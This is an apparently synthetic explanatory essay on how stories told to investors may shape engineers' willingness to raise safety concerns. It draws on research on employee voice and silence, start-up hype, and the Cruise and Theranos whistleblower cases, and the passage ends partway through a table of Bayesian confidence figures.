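# How investor narratives shape engineers' willingness to raise safety concerns

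## Speaking up, silence and investor narratives

Young technology companies often spend money for years before they earn much, and they raise it by telling investors what the company will become. They describe the product, its market and, quite often, a founder with the rare judgement to get the company there. Employees hear this story too, and some of them will find evidence that the product could hurt someone. Organisational researchers have studied for decades what makes people report such evidence or keep it to themselves, but they have seldom tested directly whether the story told to investors changes that choice.

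Suppose an engineer works at a start-up that makes battery packs for small electric aircraft. In five weeks the company will hold a funding round, selling new shares to investors, and the founder has been telling those investors that the packs are ready to fly. One of the twelve packs on her test stand catches fire. She could only log the result, or she could propose better cooling for the next version. She could also tell the head of engineering that the planned demonstration flight should not go ahead. If that fails, she could report the problem to the aviation regulator.

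### The terms

An investor narrative is an account of a company's future that justifies its funding and valuation. Founders give it to investors, or investors give it about founders. The phrase "ready to fly" is part of one such narrative. In a heroic founder narrative, success depends on one exceptional person whose judgement others should trust, so people easily hear a doubt about the battery packs as a doubt about the founder. An investor narrative can also be sober and free of hype, which is a shared and fast-rising expectation about a technology or company that goes beyond the evidence.

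Voice means voluntarily telling someone at work about a problem or an idea when that person could act on it. An engineer who goes to the head of engineering's office to argue about the flight is using voice. Filing the log entry doesn't count, because reporting test results is part of an engineer's job.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of voice by content. Promotive voice suggests an improvement, like the better cooling system, while prohibitive voice says that something is harmful or should stop. A safety concern is prohibitive voice because the speaker is warning that people may get hurt unless the company stops or changes what it is doing. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of what happens to employees after they speak up, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) explain that prohibitive voice may be riskier for the speaker because listeners often miss the good intention behind a warning and react defensively.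 A funding round probably makes this worse, because a delay would hurt the company now, while nobody would see the crash it prevented.

The two kinds of voice also seem to have somewhat different causes. Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh surveyed 239 employees in China and their supervisors (summarised for managers by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2013). Psychological safety, roughly the expectation that speaking up will turn out well for the speaker, predicted prohibitive voice more strongly than the other motives they measured did. A felt obligation to bring about change strongly predicted promotive voice. If that holds elsewhere, a company could hear plenty of ideas from its employees but few warnings.

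Silence is knowingly holding back a concern from people who could act on it. An engineer who has persuaded herself that a fire was a fluke is not silent, because she has no concern to hold back. The distinction matters because an investor narrative might affect both what she believes about the fire and what she dares to say.

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. It partly overlaps with voice. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarises a review of the field by the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, who restricts voice to informal upward communication and excludes external whistleblowing. On these definitions, the engineer's warning to the head of engineering can be both voice and whistleblowing, while her call to the regulator is only whistleblowing. Either may bring retaliation,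 which is harm an employee suffers because of a report, such as exclusion, dismissal or a lawsuit.

### Why employees keep quiet

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) uses its title to mean the widespread withholding of information about potential problems by employees. It focuses more on why whole workforces go quiet than on why individuals do. Morrison and Milliken's explanation, which they retell for managers in *Sounds of Silence*, starts with senior managers, who fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Many also hold unstated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who think this way build few channels for bad news and receive it coldly. Employees then discuss what they have seen. If someone disagrees with a policy and later misses a promotion, colleagues connect the two events,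 perhaps wrongly, and the belief that critics suffer soon spreads.

This was a theory about managers in general, but the belief that management knows best closely resembles the heroic founder narrative. Investors plausibly add outside confirmation, because people with money at stake have endorsed the founder's judgement, while an employee who doubts it has only her test results as support.

Morrison and Milliken cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. About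 half (51 percent) said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Of the 34, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it.

The 85 percent figure is the share of interviewees who had ever held back a concern, not the share of concerns that go unreported. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who had volunteered to talk about this subject, and the topic they most often avoided was the poor performance of a colleague or boss. Ethical or fairness issues came up in 20 percent of the interviews. People may find it easier or harder to mention a burning battery than an incompetent manager.

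The reasons they gave will probably stay true longer than the percentages. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5 percent feared damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing. Fewer, 22.5 percent, feared retaliation or punishment, which whistleblowing laws mostly address.

Teams in the same organisation can differ in how willing they are to report mistakes. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, compared hospital teams and found that nurses on one routinely reported medication errors, while a nurse on another said of mistakes, "You get put on trial!" In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) later used the term team psychological safety for the shared belief that nobody will punish members for speaking up or hold it against them. She separates it from cohesiveness, because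 people in close-knit groups may become less willing to disagree. Employees at a start-up that has united behind its mission could therefore get along well but still be reluctant to object.

Edmondson argued that people reveal errors when they expect no rejection and believe the team can use the information. She measured both beliefs in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety was associated with asking for help, discussing errors and similar behaviour. Once she controlled for it, confidence in the team's abilities was not. These were correlations in one firm, and confidence in a team only loosely reflects confidence that a particular warning will work, so the result does not rule out that people also stay silent because they think speaking up is futile.

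Some silence involves hardly any weighing at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to study beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, beliefs that people take for granted and no longer test. They identified five, which Agility Visual, a consultancy, lists with sample wordings:

- whoever helped create a process will take offence at suggestions to change it
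- one should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution
- one should not raise problems with the boss in front of people higher up
- one should not embarrass the boss in front of the group
- speaking up harms one's career

The engineer would face several of these at once. She has had one fire in twelve tests, she has no fix, and the founder may have designed the packs.

Detert and Edmondson found that such beliefs helped to explain silence beyond the factors already known to matter. They traced the beliefs largely to childhood and school, in which case an employer's story would have little influence on them. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, doubt that the beliefs are so fixed. Among 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, they found that members of the same team or organisation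 tended to share them. This is consistent with people learning the beliefs at work but does not prove it, since the researchers did not follow the beliefs over time.

### What software engineers do with ethical concerns

Almost all of this research is about employees in general, but for *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did next. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The engineers had been coding for 17 years on average, and most of the interviewees worked outside the giant technology companies. They had answered posts on sites such as Twitter and programming forums, which drew people with a story to tell, and Widder and colleagues make no claim about how common any concern is. Respondents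 most often raised concerns about military uses (17 respondents), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Those concerned about military uses mostly feared that their work would injure or kill people. Few others raised concerns about physical safety, such as the safety of autonomous vehicles.

The outcome depended most on how much of the business a concern called into question. One engineer reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Everybody was nervous after several well-known crane accidents, and the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. The same engineer also objected to rounding off map coordinates in a way that would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He proposed a fix, but the client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and objected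 to payday lending. He saw no point in raising it with the founders, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business."

Of the study's findings, this one bears most on investor narratives, although Widder and colleagues did not examine them. How large a concern a failed test is depends partly on what the company has promised. If the founder has told investors that the packs need another year of work, a fire is the kind of bug that year is meant to find. If the founder has told them the packs are "ready to fly", the same fire contradicts the claim on which the funding rests.

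The engineers' responses ranged from technical fixes to resignation. Some framed ethical concerns in business terms. One talked his managers out of facial identification by pointing out that the team was too small to build it. Others did deliberately poor work or asked for another project. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not risk patients' lives for a rushed update, and management reassessed it. A few projects collapsed after an engineer resigned, but in other cases the company hired a replacement.

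Money, dependants, work visas and hostile managers held people back from speaking up. Some respondents also found it harder to object to a boss they liked. One interviewee, whose former employer had sold user data while scrambling for revenue, said that almost everyone will do something uncomfortable rather than close the business. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns revenue more than a story told to investors, but it is the study's closest evidence on the pressure of a funding round.

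A larger survey offers better evidence of compliance than of silence. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), researchers in Oslo reported on 421 developers surveyed by a research firm in 2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and about 74 percent would build a feature that restricts certain freedoms. IT Brew describes this as turning a blind eye, but developers who would build such a feature aren't necessarily keeping quiet about a concern, since they may object before building it or see nothing wrong with it.

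### A simple model of the decision

The inequality below is an illustration. Nobody has estimated it. The engineer speaks when

**q × p × B > r × L + S**

Here q is how likely she thinks the harm is, p is the chance that speaking up prevents it, and B is what preventing it is worth to her. On the right, r is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss it would bring, and S is the social cost she bears even if nobody retaliates. The reasons for silence that Milliken and colleagues collected fit these terms fairly well. Negative labels and damaged relationships are part of S, futility corresponds to a low p, and fear of punishment corresponds to r and L.

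Invented numbers illustrate the inequality. Let q be 0.2, p 0.3 and B 100, in arbitrary units, so that the left side is 6. With r at 0.1, L at 40 and S at 1, the right side is 5, and she speaks up. Suppose the founder's confidence then influences her and q falls to 0.15. The left side drops to 4.5 and she says nothing, although nobody has threatened her and the pack still burned. Small changes also compound, so cutting q, p and B by a fifth each reduces the left side by almost half. If p is zero, the left side is zero however large the danger is.

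An investor narrative could in principle affect every term. Belief in the product may lower q. A founder's reputation for genius, or a launch date that investors already know, may make p look very low. Colleagues who have staked years on the story may raise S, and a higher valuation raises L for an engineer who could lose her shares. B could rise or fall, since an engineer who thinks electric aircraft will save many lives may resent any delay, or may want above all to prevent a crash that would ruin the company. The narrative may even help her, because she can cite any promise of safety the founder has made to investors.

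The model has known faults. Milliken and colleagues compare silence to this kind of calculation but object that it leaves out fear, which brings bad outcomes to mind and so may inflate r. People can also stay silent without calculating at all, because of the taken-for-granted rules that Detert and Edmondson describe. The inequality also assumes that silence does the engineer no harm, but one engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed was so distressed by what his employer wanted from him that he threw up in the parking lot before work. The terms are best read as places where investor narratives might have an effect.

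They also suggest an order for the evidence. The story can't change any term until it reaches the engineer, so how it travels from pitch to workplace comes first. Belief in the mission mainly affects q, and the case to examine is the blood-testing company Theranos. Admiration for a leader and identification, the degree to which employees treat the company's successes and failures as their own, affect both q and S. Shares and exit agreements come under L. What happened to earlier warnings at the submersible operator OceanGate, the aircraft maker Boeing and the phone maker Nokia affects p and r, because employees notice what comes of such warnings. AI companies are a harder case, since some of them tell investors that their own technology may be dangerous. Reporting channels, boards and whistleblower laws follow, as attempts to raise p or lower r and L, and then a judgement on how much of the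 whole chain the evidence supports.

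## How a story told to investors reaches employees

Investors have little to judge a start-up by, because it has few sales, its technology may not work yet, and nobody knows how many people will want the product. IESE Insight's *Crossing the line*, a business school's summary of research on entrepreneurs, reports that most founders respond by talking about the future in ambitious but vague terms and playing down the risks. They also rely on signs of credibility, such as an established partner or the right offices.

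The way venture capital funds make money pushes founders to tell an ambitious story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and hopes to triple its $100 million. Twelve companies fail, and seven only return what the fund paid, a total of $35 million. The last company has to bring in $265 million, or 53 times the fund's stake. If one of the seven had returned double the fund's stake, the fund would have gained only another $5 million, so it has little reason to back a sound, modest business. The founder of the battery start-up therefore has a reason to talk about replacing every short flight in Europe, even if the first customers will be a few flying clubs.

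### How much hype investors reward

Garud, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Hype in entrepreneurial settings*, distinguish hyping from hype. Entrepreneurs are hyping when they use exciting language about the future before anyone has shown that the technology works or that the business can make money. If this creates hype and the venture then disappoints people, the momentum reverses and the idea may even become an embarrassment, though interest sometimes revives.

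Investors seem to reward hype, up to a point. *Hype* (Rady, Townsend and colleagues, 2025) examined 302 AI start-ups that raised 880 rounds of venture capital between 2011 and 2023. It measured hype in nearly 20,000 press releases from the years before those rounds, counting words such as "revolutionary" and "game-changing" and gauging the use of exaggeration and superlatives. Low to moderate hype was associated with higher valuations, but past a tipping point, more hype was associated with lower ones.

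Investors tolerated more hype from companies that consistently presented themselves as AI companies and from those with growing revenue. They also tolerated more when the media were covering AI heavily and when buyers were acquiring many other AI companies. When all four conditions held, the penalty disappeared, and increasingly bold claims went with higher valuations.

These are associations, and investors also saw accounts and pitches that never appeared in press releases. But the pattern suggests that investors restrain exaggeration least when a field is fashionable, which is also when founders are tempted to promise the most. Rady and colleagues did not study employees, but employees can also read press releases.

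### Deadlines and hiring

Promises made to investors reach engineers through the test schedule, even if the engineers never see the pitch. If the founder has promised a demonstration flight before the funding round closes, the head of engineering has to plan backwards from that date, which leaves no room for a month of repeat tests after a fire.

In *Living up to the hype*, Logue and Grimes studied three new ventures in impact investing, which seeks social benefits as well as profit. They argue that hype can win a venture early support, but that supporters then expect certain things by a certain time, which leaves the venture less free to change course. The University of Oklahoma's *Mastering Momentum* describes research by Matthew Wood, David Scheaf and Sean Dwyer on crowdfunded ventures, which raise small sums from many backers. The researchers treat hype as a commitment to a date and ask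 what happens when the venture misses it. Both studies concern ventures' dealings with their supporters, so the idea that a promised date affects an engineer's decision about a test is an inference.

A story told to investors could plausibly affect whether an engineer raises safety concerns even if she doesn't believe it. She may think the founder is unrealistic and still expect nobody to move the promised date.

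Founders also use the story to hire. An engineer who joins takes a risk much like an investor's, because she would leave a steady job for a company that may not exist in two years. The founder can tell her much the same thing investors hear, that the company will be very large and very important.

Kim and Kim, in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, take it as known that founders attract recruits by signalling a start-up's mission, culture and potential. They used census data that match employees to employers to ask whether founders also affect who stays. A founder and employees may both leave because the company is in trouble, so Kim and Kim paid special attention to founders who died prematurely, since such deaths probably have little to do with how the business is doing.

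Founder departures significantly increased employee turnover. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, where the founder might be expected to matter less. It was also stronger among employees who had overlapped with the founder for longer or were the same sex as the founder.

This is good evidence that founders help keep employees from leaving, but it doesn't establish that their stories do. The role of shared time suggests that working relationships matter, and some people may have left because they feared for a company without its founder. The data cover employees in general, not just engineers, and measure turnover rather than whether people raise concerns. Someone who stays for the founder's sake might keep quiet about a doubt to protect the founder, or might raise it for the same reason.

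### War, founder mode and a list of enemies

Some founders tell employees that the company's future depends on their devotion to it. In *Airbnb*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, recalls calling a company meeting in 2011 and announcing, "This is war." He told the staff that missionaries always beat mercenaries and that Airbnb would win because its people cared more. The speech was about competitors, not safety. But in a company that expects to win through devotion, an engineer who asks for a delay can seem less committed.

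Investors have published their own versions of such ideas. The three best known are general arguments about leadership and technology that founders can apply to their own companies. They are not investor narratives in the strict sense, because none describes the future of one company.

*Peacetime CEO/Wartime CEO* (Horowitz, 2011) distinguishes companies at peace, which have a large advantage in a growing market, from companies at war, which face an imminent threat to their existence. Ben Horowitz, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that the two conditions need different management and that most management books describe only peacetime. His examples of wartime include Intel's exit in the 1980s from the memory business, which employed 80 percent of its staff, and Apple when Steve Jobs returned and the company was weeks from bankruptcy. In such a crisis,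 Horowitz wrote, survival depends on strict adherence to the mission, and the chief executive "neither indulges consensus-building nor tolerates disagreements".

Horowitz meant this for companies whose survival was at risk. Crawford's *Startups are born into wartime* extends it to start-ups in general, making an emergency exception the normal condition of a young company. The idea is still in circulation, and in January 2026 a16z re-released *Wartime vs Peacetime*, a conversation between Horowitz and Conde.

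In *Complicit by Design*, an essay for the professional ethics fellowship FASPE, a software engineer named Chris describes what the language can do in practice. Chris was an intern at a software start-up when its founder sent everyone a memo declaring war on the largest competitor. Chris and colleagues dismissed it as another oddity. Over the next few months, the company laid off whole teams that needed clarification before they could finish their work, and it fired employees who raised ethical questions about its products. Many others resigned. Chris later met the same rhetoric at other companies, where the supposed threat was cryptocurrencies, high interest rates or AI.

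This is one person's account of an unnamed company, and the link between the memo and Horowitz is Chris's own. The employees raised ethical questions, which may not have concerned physical danger. Still, the account shows how an investor's essay can reach engineers without anyone having to believe it, because the staff did not take the memo seriously but could all see who lost their jobs.

An engineer could also use Horowitz's essay to argue for postponing the flight. In the essay, the wartime chief executive cares about even the smallest detail if it interferes with the company's main objective. A burning battery pack is such a detail if a crash would ruin the company.

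Paul Graham's essay "Founder Mode" comes closer to the heroic founder narrative. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which funds and advises early-stage start-ups. Ma (2024) reported in *Startup guru Paul Graham eviscerates Silicon Valley’s conventional wisdom about founders* that he was responding to a talk in which Chesky said that advice to hire good people and leave them alone had been disastrous for Airbnb. Graham argued that this is advice for professional managers, that founders can do things managers can't, and that founders should stay involved in the details. He also wrote that senior executives, as a class, include "some of the most skillful liars in the world".

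Founder mode could help or hinder an engineer who wants to raise a safety concern. Graham predicted that meetings between top executives and employees without their direct supervisors would become normal, and such a meeting would let the engineer report a problem that her manager wants to hide. But a founder who has learned to distrust professional executives may also distrust the head of safety. *Reflections on Founder Mode* (Cantrill, 2024) quotes Graham's prediction that people would start misusing the concept as soon as it became established.

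The third text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), is about technology as a whole. Marc Andreessen, the other founder of a16z, argues that technology is the main source of growth, that growth brings nearly everything else people value, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths. He then lists enemies, which he says are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He claims that a "demoralization campaign" has attacked technology under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

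Some of these are also the names of jobs. Many technology companies have trust and safety teams, and a risk manager at a company funded by a16z could reasonably wonder what its investors think of the work. But the manifesto also praises free inquiry, challenges to experts and decisions made by "the people with actual information", who would include the engineer at the test stand. Andreessen was attacking what he considers a pessimistic culture and gave no advice on how to treat employees who report defects. It is not known whether anyone has kept quiet because of the manifesto.

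### Excitement under attack at a fintech company

*When hype collides with morality* (Hampel and Dalpiaz, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what a growth story does inside a company. Earlier research on hype had mostly overlooked what happens among staff. Hampel and Dalpiaz followed one hyped financial technology (fintech) company as it lost and then repaired its reputation as a morally acceptable business. They examined how the company framed the moral boundaries of growth, meaning what it would and wouldn't do to grow.

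In its early years, the consumer loan company pursued growth above all else. Imperial College London's *The hidden cost of startup buzz*, in which Hampel summarises the research, reports that employees concluded it did not matter how their actions affected other people. The company regularly let customers down. Regulators fined it more and more often, and coverage in the press and on social media grew hostile.

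Some employees enjoyed criticism on this scale, though it might have made them doubt what they were doing. Hampel and Dalpiaz call this "antagonistic excitement", an enthusiasm for acting against the norms of the outside world. One employee was thrilled when crowds protested against the company's rule-breaking and recalled, "You live off that adrenaline." The growth frame and this excitement contributed to what Hampel and Dalpiaz call a hubristic culture, which supported reckless conduct. In this culture, employees felt entitled to break rules without caring about the consequences.

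The company recovered by redefining growth as helping customers handle financial difficulties responsibly, instead of pursuing short-term gains above all else. It also became more open about mistakes, including by holding regular all-staff meetings to acknowledge them and discuss how to fix them. Hampel, in *How to Avoid Hubris When Growing Your Start-Up*, reports that the default rate on its consumer loans halved over three years and that the regulatory fines stopped. On the employer-rating site Glassdoor, 70 percent of employees said they would recommend the company to a friend. The company later left the market because of new regulations, which Hampel takes as a sign of a volatile industry rather than a failure of the reform.

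The case suggests that a growth story can keep employees from having concerns to raise. Hampel warns that employees who get excited about breaking rules may lose the ability to care about harm to outsiders. An employee who still has a concern must raise it with colleagues who enjoy being attacked and may hear it as another attack.

It is uncertain how far this applies to engineers and physical danger. Hampel and Dalpiaz studied one company, where the harm was financial. The company changed its aims, lending and meetings while regulators were fining it, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new framing alone. Fewer fines and defaults also show better conduct, but they don't show that staff gave more warnings.

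Sundermeier, Gersch and Freiling concluded from expert interviews and two case studies of start-up founders that hubristic founders are likely to fail overall but are very good at presenting a vision and steering employees through critical situations. The confidence that helps employees through those situations could also make them slow to accept a bad test result.

### When the product falls behind the story

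Unlike the fintech company, which broke rules in full view of protesters, other companies hide that their product does not match what they promised. *The Dark Side of Entrepreneurial Framing* (Garud, Snihur and colleagues, 2025) offers a model of how even founders who began honestly can end up doing this. The model draws on temporal construal theory, the idea in psychology that people think about distant events in broad outline and near ones in concrete detail.

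While the product is years away, a vague, exciting description satisfies everyone. Once the company begins building, a gap opens between what people expect and what the product can do, and investors, customers and regulators begin to ask for details in exchange for continued support. A founder who can no longer be vague may omit, embellish or invent details. If the gap remains, the founder may promise even harder goals to keep support, deceive people further, and rationalize all of it. If someone exposes the deception publicly, the venture can lose its legitimacy altogether.

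For the battery company, the danger comes when investors stop asking about the future of flight and start asking for test results. The engineer has those results, and they include a fire. Investors could still have believed a vaguer story after that fire.

Employees also help keep such stories going. IESE Insight says some do so because they fear causing trouble, and others because they are emotionally and financially invested in the vision. At the Fyre Festival, a luxury music event in the Bahamas that collapsed, employees reported that the founder, Billy McFarland, kept promising more lavish accommodation while the team lacked the means to deliver the villas it had already sold. When such a deception comes out, the people who went along with it usually blame the founder alone.

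Court records fit part of this theoretical model. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (Weiss and Radoynovska, 2026) analyses ventures whose founders faced prosecution for fraud between 2000 and 2023. The founders faked rapid growth to hide poor performance, and the wider the gap between expectations and reality, the more elaborate the deception. A more elaborate deception presumably needs more employees to stay silent. The sample includes only prosecuted founders, so it can't show how often a widening gap leads to fraud, or how often an employee's objection stops it.

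In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck and colleagues assembled cases involving 654 venture-backed American start-ups. The founders' personal traits predicted fraud less well than the companies' financing and governance. Fraud was more common where the first funding came in a hot market and where contracts favoured the founder. This agrees with the deception model on one important point, that the pressure to deceive comes partly from the circumstances of funding and not only from the founder's character.

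### The missing count of safety reports

In May 2022, someone claiming to be a veteran employee of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, wrote anonymously to the California Public Utilities Commission. According to The Detroit Bureau, the writer claimed that most colleagues thought the company had launched its taxis too soon but were afraid to say so "because of expectations from leadership and investors". The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* reports that the commission received the letter nearly two weeks before it allowed Cruise to charge passengers for driverless rides.

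Smart Cities Dive noted that the *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the letter, could not verify that its writer worked at Cruise. Cruise responded with an April 2022 survey of more than 2,000 employees, in which 94 percent agreed with a statement about safety, according to AutoSpies' *Whistleblower Brings Cruise Robotaxi Service Under Review For Safety Concerns*. The survey is a weak rebuttal, because people who are afraid to admit doubts at work may also hide them in a company survey. The letter is weak evidence too, because it gives one unidentified person's impression of what colleagues believed and feared. It also refers to leadership and investors together, so it can't show how much of the fear came from investors.

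The other works show, with varying strength, that founders and investors bring such stories into companies, where the stories can affect hiring, schedules and conduct. None measures whether engineers then report fewer dangers. Researchers could test this by comparing the faults engineers record in test logs with those they raise with managers, before and after a company makes a large promise to investors. Counting only the reports to managers would not be enough, since a fall could mean the product had improved. Reports could also rise, because hype makes some people angry as well as hopeful. *Legitimacy Perceptions Amid Institutional Pluralism* (2025) lists whistleblowing among the reactions hype can trigger.

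## Belief in the mission and the judgement of risk at Theranos

An engineer who believes strongly in her company's mission may treat a failed test as an ordinary setback. In the inequality, her belief lowers q, her estimate of how likely harm is. If q falls far enough, she has no concern to raise, even if it would be safe to speak up.

Researchers studying this effect often discuss Theranos, a Silicon Valley company that tested patients' blood on a machine that its laboratory staff could see was failing. Most of those staff were scientists, but some engineers and designers also objected.

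### The claims and the machine

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19. She wanted to build a small machine that could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, so that people would learn of an illness while doctors could still treat it. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who was in a relationship with Holmes, joined in 2009 and became president and chief operating officer. The company raised more than $700 million and reached a valuation of $10 billion, according to *Despotic Leadership and Ideological Manipulation at Theranos* (Tourish and Willmott, 2023).

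Trial evidence in *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion on the fraud cases against Holmes and Balwani, shows that investors heard false claims that drug companies had validated the technology and that the US military was using it on the battlefield. Holmes herself had put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports. Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, yet one investor received documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015.

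Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples but ran only twelve of them on the Edison, the only machine of its own that it used on patients. It ran the others on equipment from other manufacturers, some of it modified. At demonstrations for investors, a Theranos device appeared to be testing their blood but was running a "null protocol" that did no testing, and staff tested some of the samples elsewhere on commercial machines.

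Laboratory staff worked with those commercial machines, so they can hardly have believed everything investors heard. But they could still have believed the Edison would work soon.

### Early objections

Several employees objected long before Theranos became famous. *Startup Ethics* (McGinn, 2022) describes ten scientists and engineers at the company who tried to prevent harm. The account draws mostly on *Bad Blood*, a book by the journalist John Carreyrou.

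In a pilot study for Pfizer, terminally ill cancer patients in Tennessee used an early prototype at home. Ana Arriola, the chief design architect, asked Holmes to pause the study until the machine was reliable. Holmes refused, citing demand from large drug companies, and told Arriola to consider whether Theranos was the right place for her. Arriola resigned. Aaron Moore, an engineer, tried out the lancets and syringes with a colleague and concluded that older patients could not be expected to use them every day without mistakes. When he kept complaining that the machine was unreliable, his boss suggested he find another company where he could be "a big fish in a small pond". He left in June 2008.

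The pharmacy chain Walgreens opened its first Theranos testing centre in September 2013. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed the development of the tests, knew that some of them were unreliable on the Edison and urged Holmes to wait. Gangakhedkar resigned that month and later testified that Holmes had said she had promised to deliver and had little choice. Holmes had made this promise to a business partner, not to investors.

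### What Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz reported

Erika Cheung joined Theranos as a laboratory associate in October 2013, straight from university. She had turned down other offers because Holmes's charisma dazzled her, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company's blood tests*. For quality control, she ran a sample with a known value before testing a patient's blood. The machine failed the check if the result was more than two standard deviations (a measure of how widely results normally scatter) from that value.

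In November the Edison failed two checks for vitamin D, and Cheung told her colleagues. FOX Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, a report of her testimony, describes the emails that followed. Balwani called the performance "beyond unacceptable", and Holmes asked how fast they could fix the problem. An employee from research and development then deleted two data points as outliers, ran the patient's sample and sent out the result. Cheung testified that this happened often and that nobody had defined what an outlier was.

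She later refused to run a hepatitis C test on the Edison and used a commercial kit instead. When she told Balwani about the failed checks, he questioned her qualifications and asked whether she wanted to work there. She resigned in April 2014.

Tyler Shultz, a colleague and friend of Cheung's, had worked on the syphilis test. The Edison detected 65 percent of infected samples on the first run and 80 percent on the second, but the company claimed 95 percent in its validation report. At 65 percent, 35 of every 100 infected people would test negative. Shultz took his doubts to Holmes, who sent him to a vice president, Daniel Young. According to McGinn, Young eventually conceded that "sometimes Elizabeth exaggerates in an interview setting".

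Shultz also questioned the company's proficiency testing, in which an outside agency sends samples to laboratories and compares their results. Theranos reported only results from commercial machines, although it often used the Edison for patients. Under a false name, and without identifying the company, Shultz described the practice to New York State's health department, and an official replied that it was a form of cheating. Shultz wrote to Holmes again, Balwani responded with a severe reprimand, and Shultz resigned. He and Cheung also took their concerns to his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board, but he dismissed them.

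In 2015 Shultz and Cheung both spoke to Carreyrou, then a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, and Theranos threatened to sue them. Shultz's legal bills came to $400,000. Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which regulates clinical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived unannounced that September. They concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy". Carreyrou's first article appeared in October. In July 2016 the agency barred Theranos from running a laboratory, and the company dissolved in September 2018.

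Holmes and Balwani stood trial separately. A jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy and of defrauding three investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Another jury convicted Balwani on every count, including those concerning patients. Holmes was originally sentenced to 135 months and Balwani to 155. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) upheld both convictions again. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has reportedly been approved to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*).

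### What engineers owe to patients and employers

McGinn judges the ten employees by four duties that he thinks all scientists and engineers have:

- not to cause harm, or an unreasonable risk of it, through their work
- to try to prevent harm from their own work, or from other people's work that they know and understand technically
- to try to warn people whom such work puts at significant risk
- to do their best for the legitimate interests of their employer or client

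The duties to prevent harm and to warn require an honest attempt, not success, and they don't automatically oblige anyone to go public. McGinn approves of Shultz's decision to talk to a journalist, but points out that Shultz did so only after top management had dismissed his concerns twice.

The word "legitimate" matters most for an employee who believes in the mission, because she may feel that she owes the company patience and that a warning at the wrong time would betray people who are trying to save lives. McGinn's fourth duty does not justify staying silent, since he does not count selling a risky product without adequate safety testing among an employer's legitimate interests. Those interests do include learning about practices that damage the company's work, so on this view Cheung was serving Theranos when she reported the failed checks.

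### How belief affects the reading of a failed test

*A Fish Rots from the Head Down* (Crivelli, Hess and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how Theranos employees came to tolerate what they later condemned. It draws on court testimony, internal emails, private messages, interviews and media reports to examine 15 years of the company's history. The study builds a theory from one case rather than testing a prediction.

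*A fish rots from the head down* (2026), a summary of the research from Crivelli's university, the University of St.Gallen, explains that founders influence employees in two ways. The first is structural, because a founder controls information, decisions and contact with outsiders. The second is symbolic, because the founder is the main source of the company's vision and sense of purpose, and so can present a questionable practice as necessary for the mission or for survival. An employee may therefore never see the evidence of a danger, or may see it but mistake it for something else.

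Start-ups often have no clear benchmarks or settled routines, so something that would look wrong in an established company can be mistaken for a temporary compromise or a technical setback. Employees who have put years of effort into a meaningful project may also doubt their own judgement before they doubt the project.

Some arithmetic illustrates both kinds of influence. If results are normally distributed, a sound machine fails a check with limits of two standard deviations about one time in 20. Cheung testified that about one check in four failed. A failure is about five times as likely on a machine this bad as on a sound one, so each failure should divide the odds that the machine is sound by five. The table applies this to two imaginary employees who see several failures in a row, assuming the failures are independent.

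| Failures in a row | Confidence of an employee who began 90% sure | Confidence of an employee who began 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 64% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 7% | 44% |

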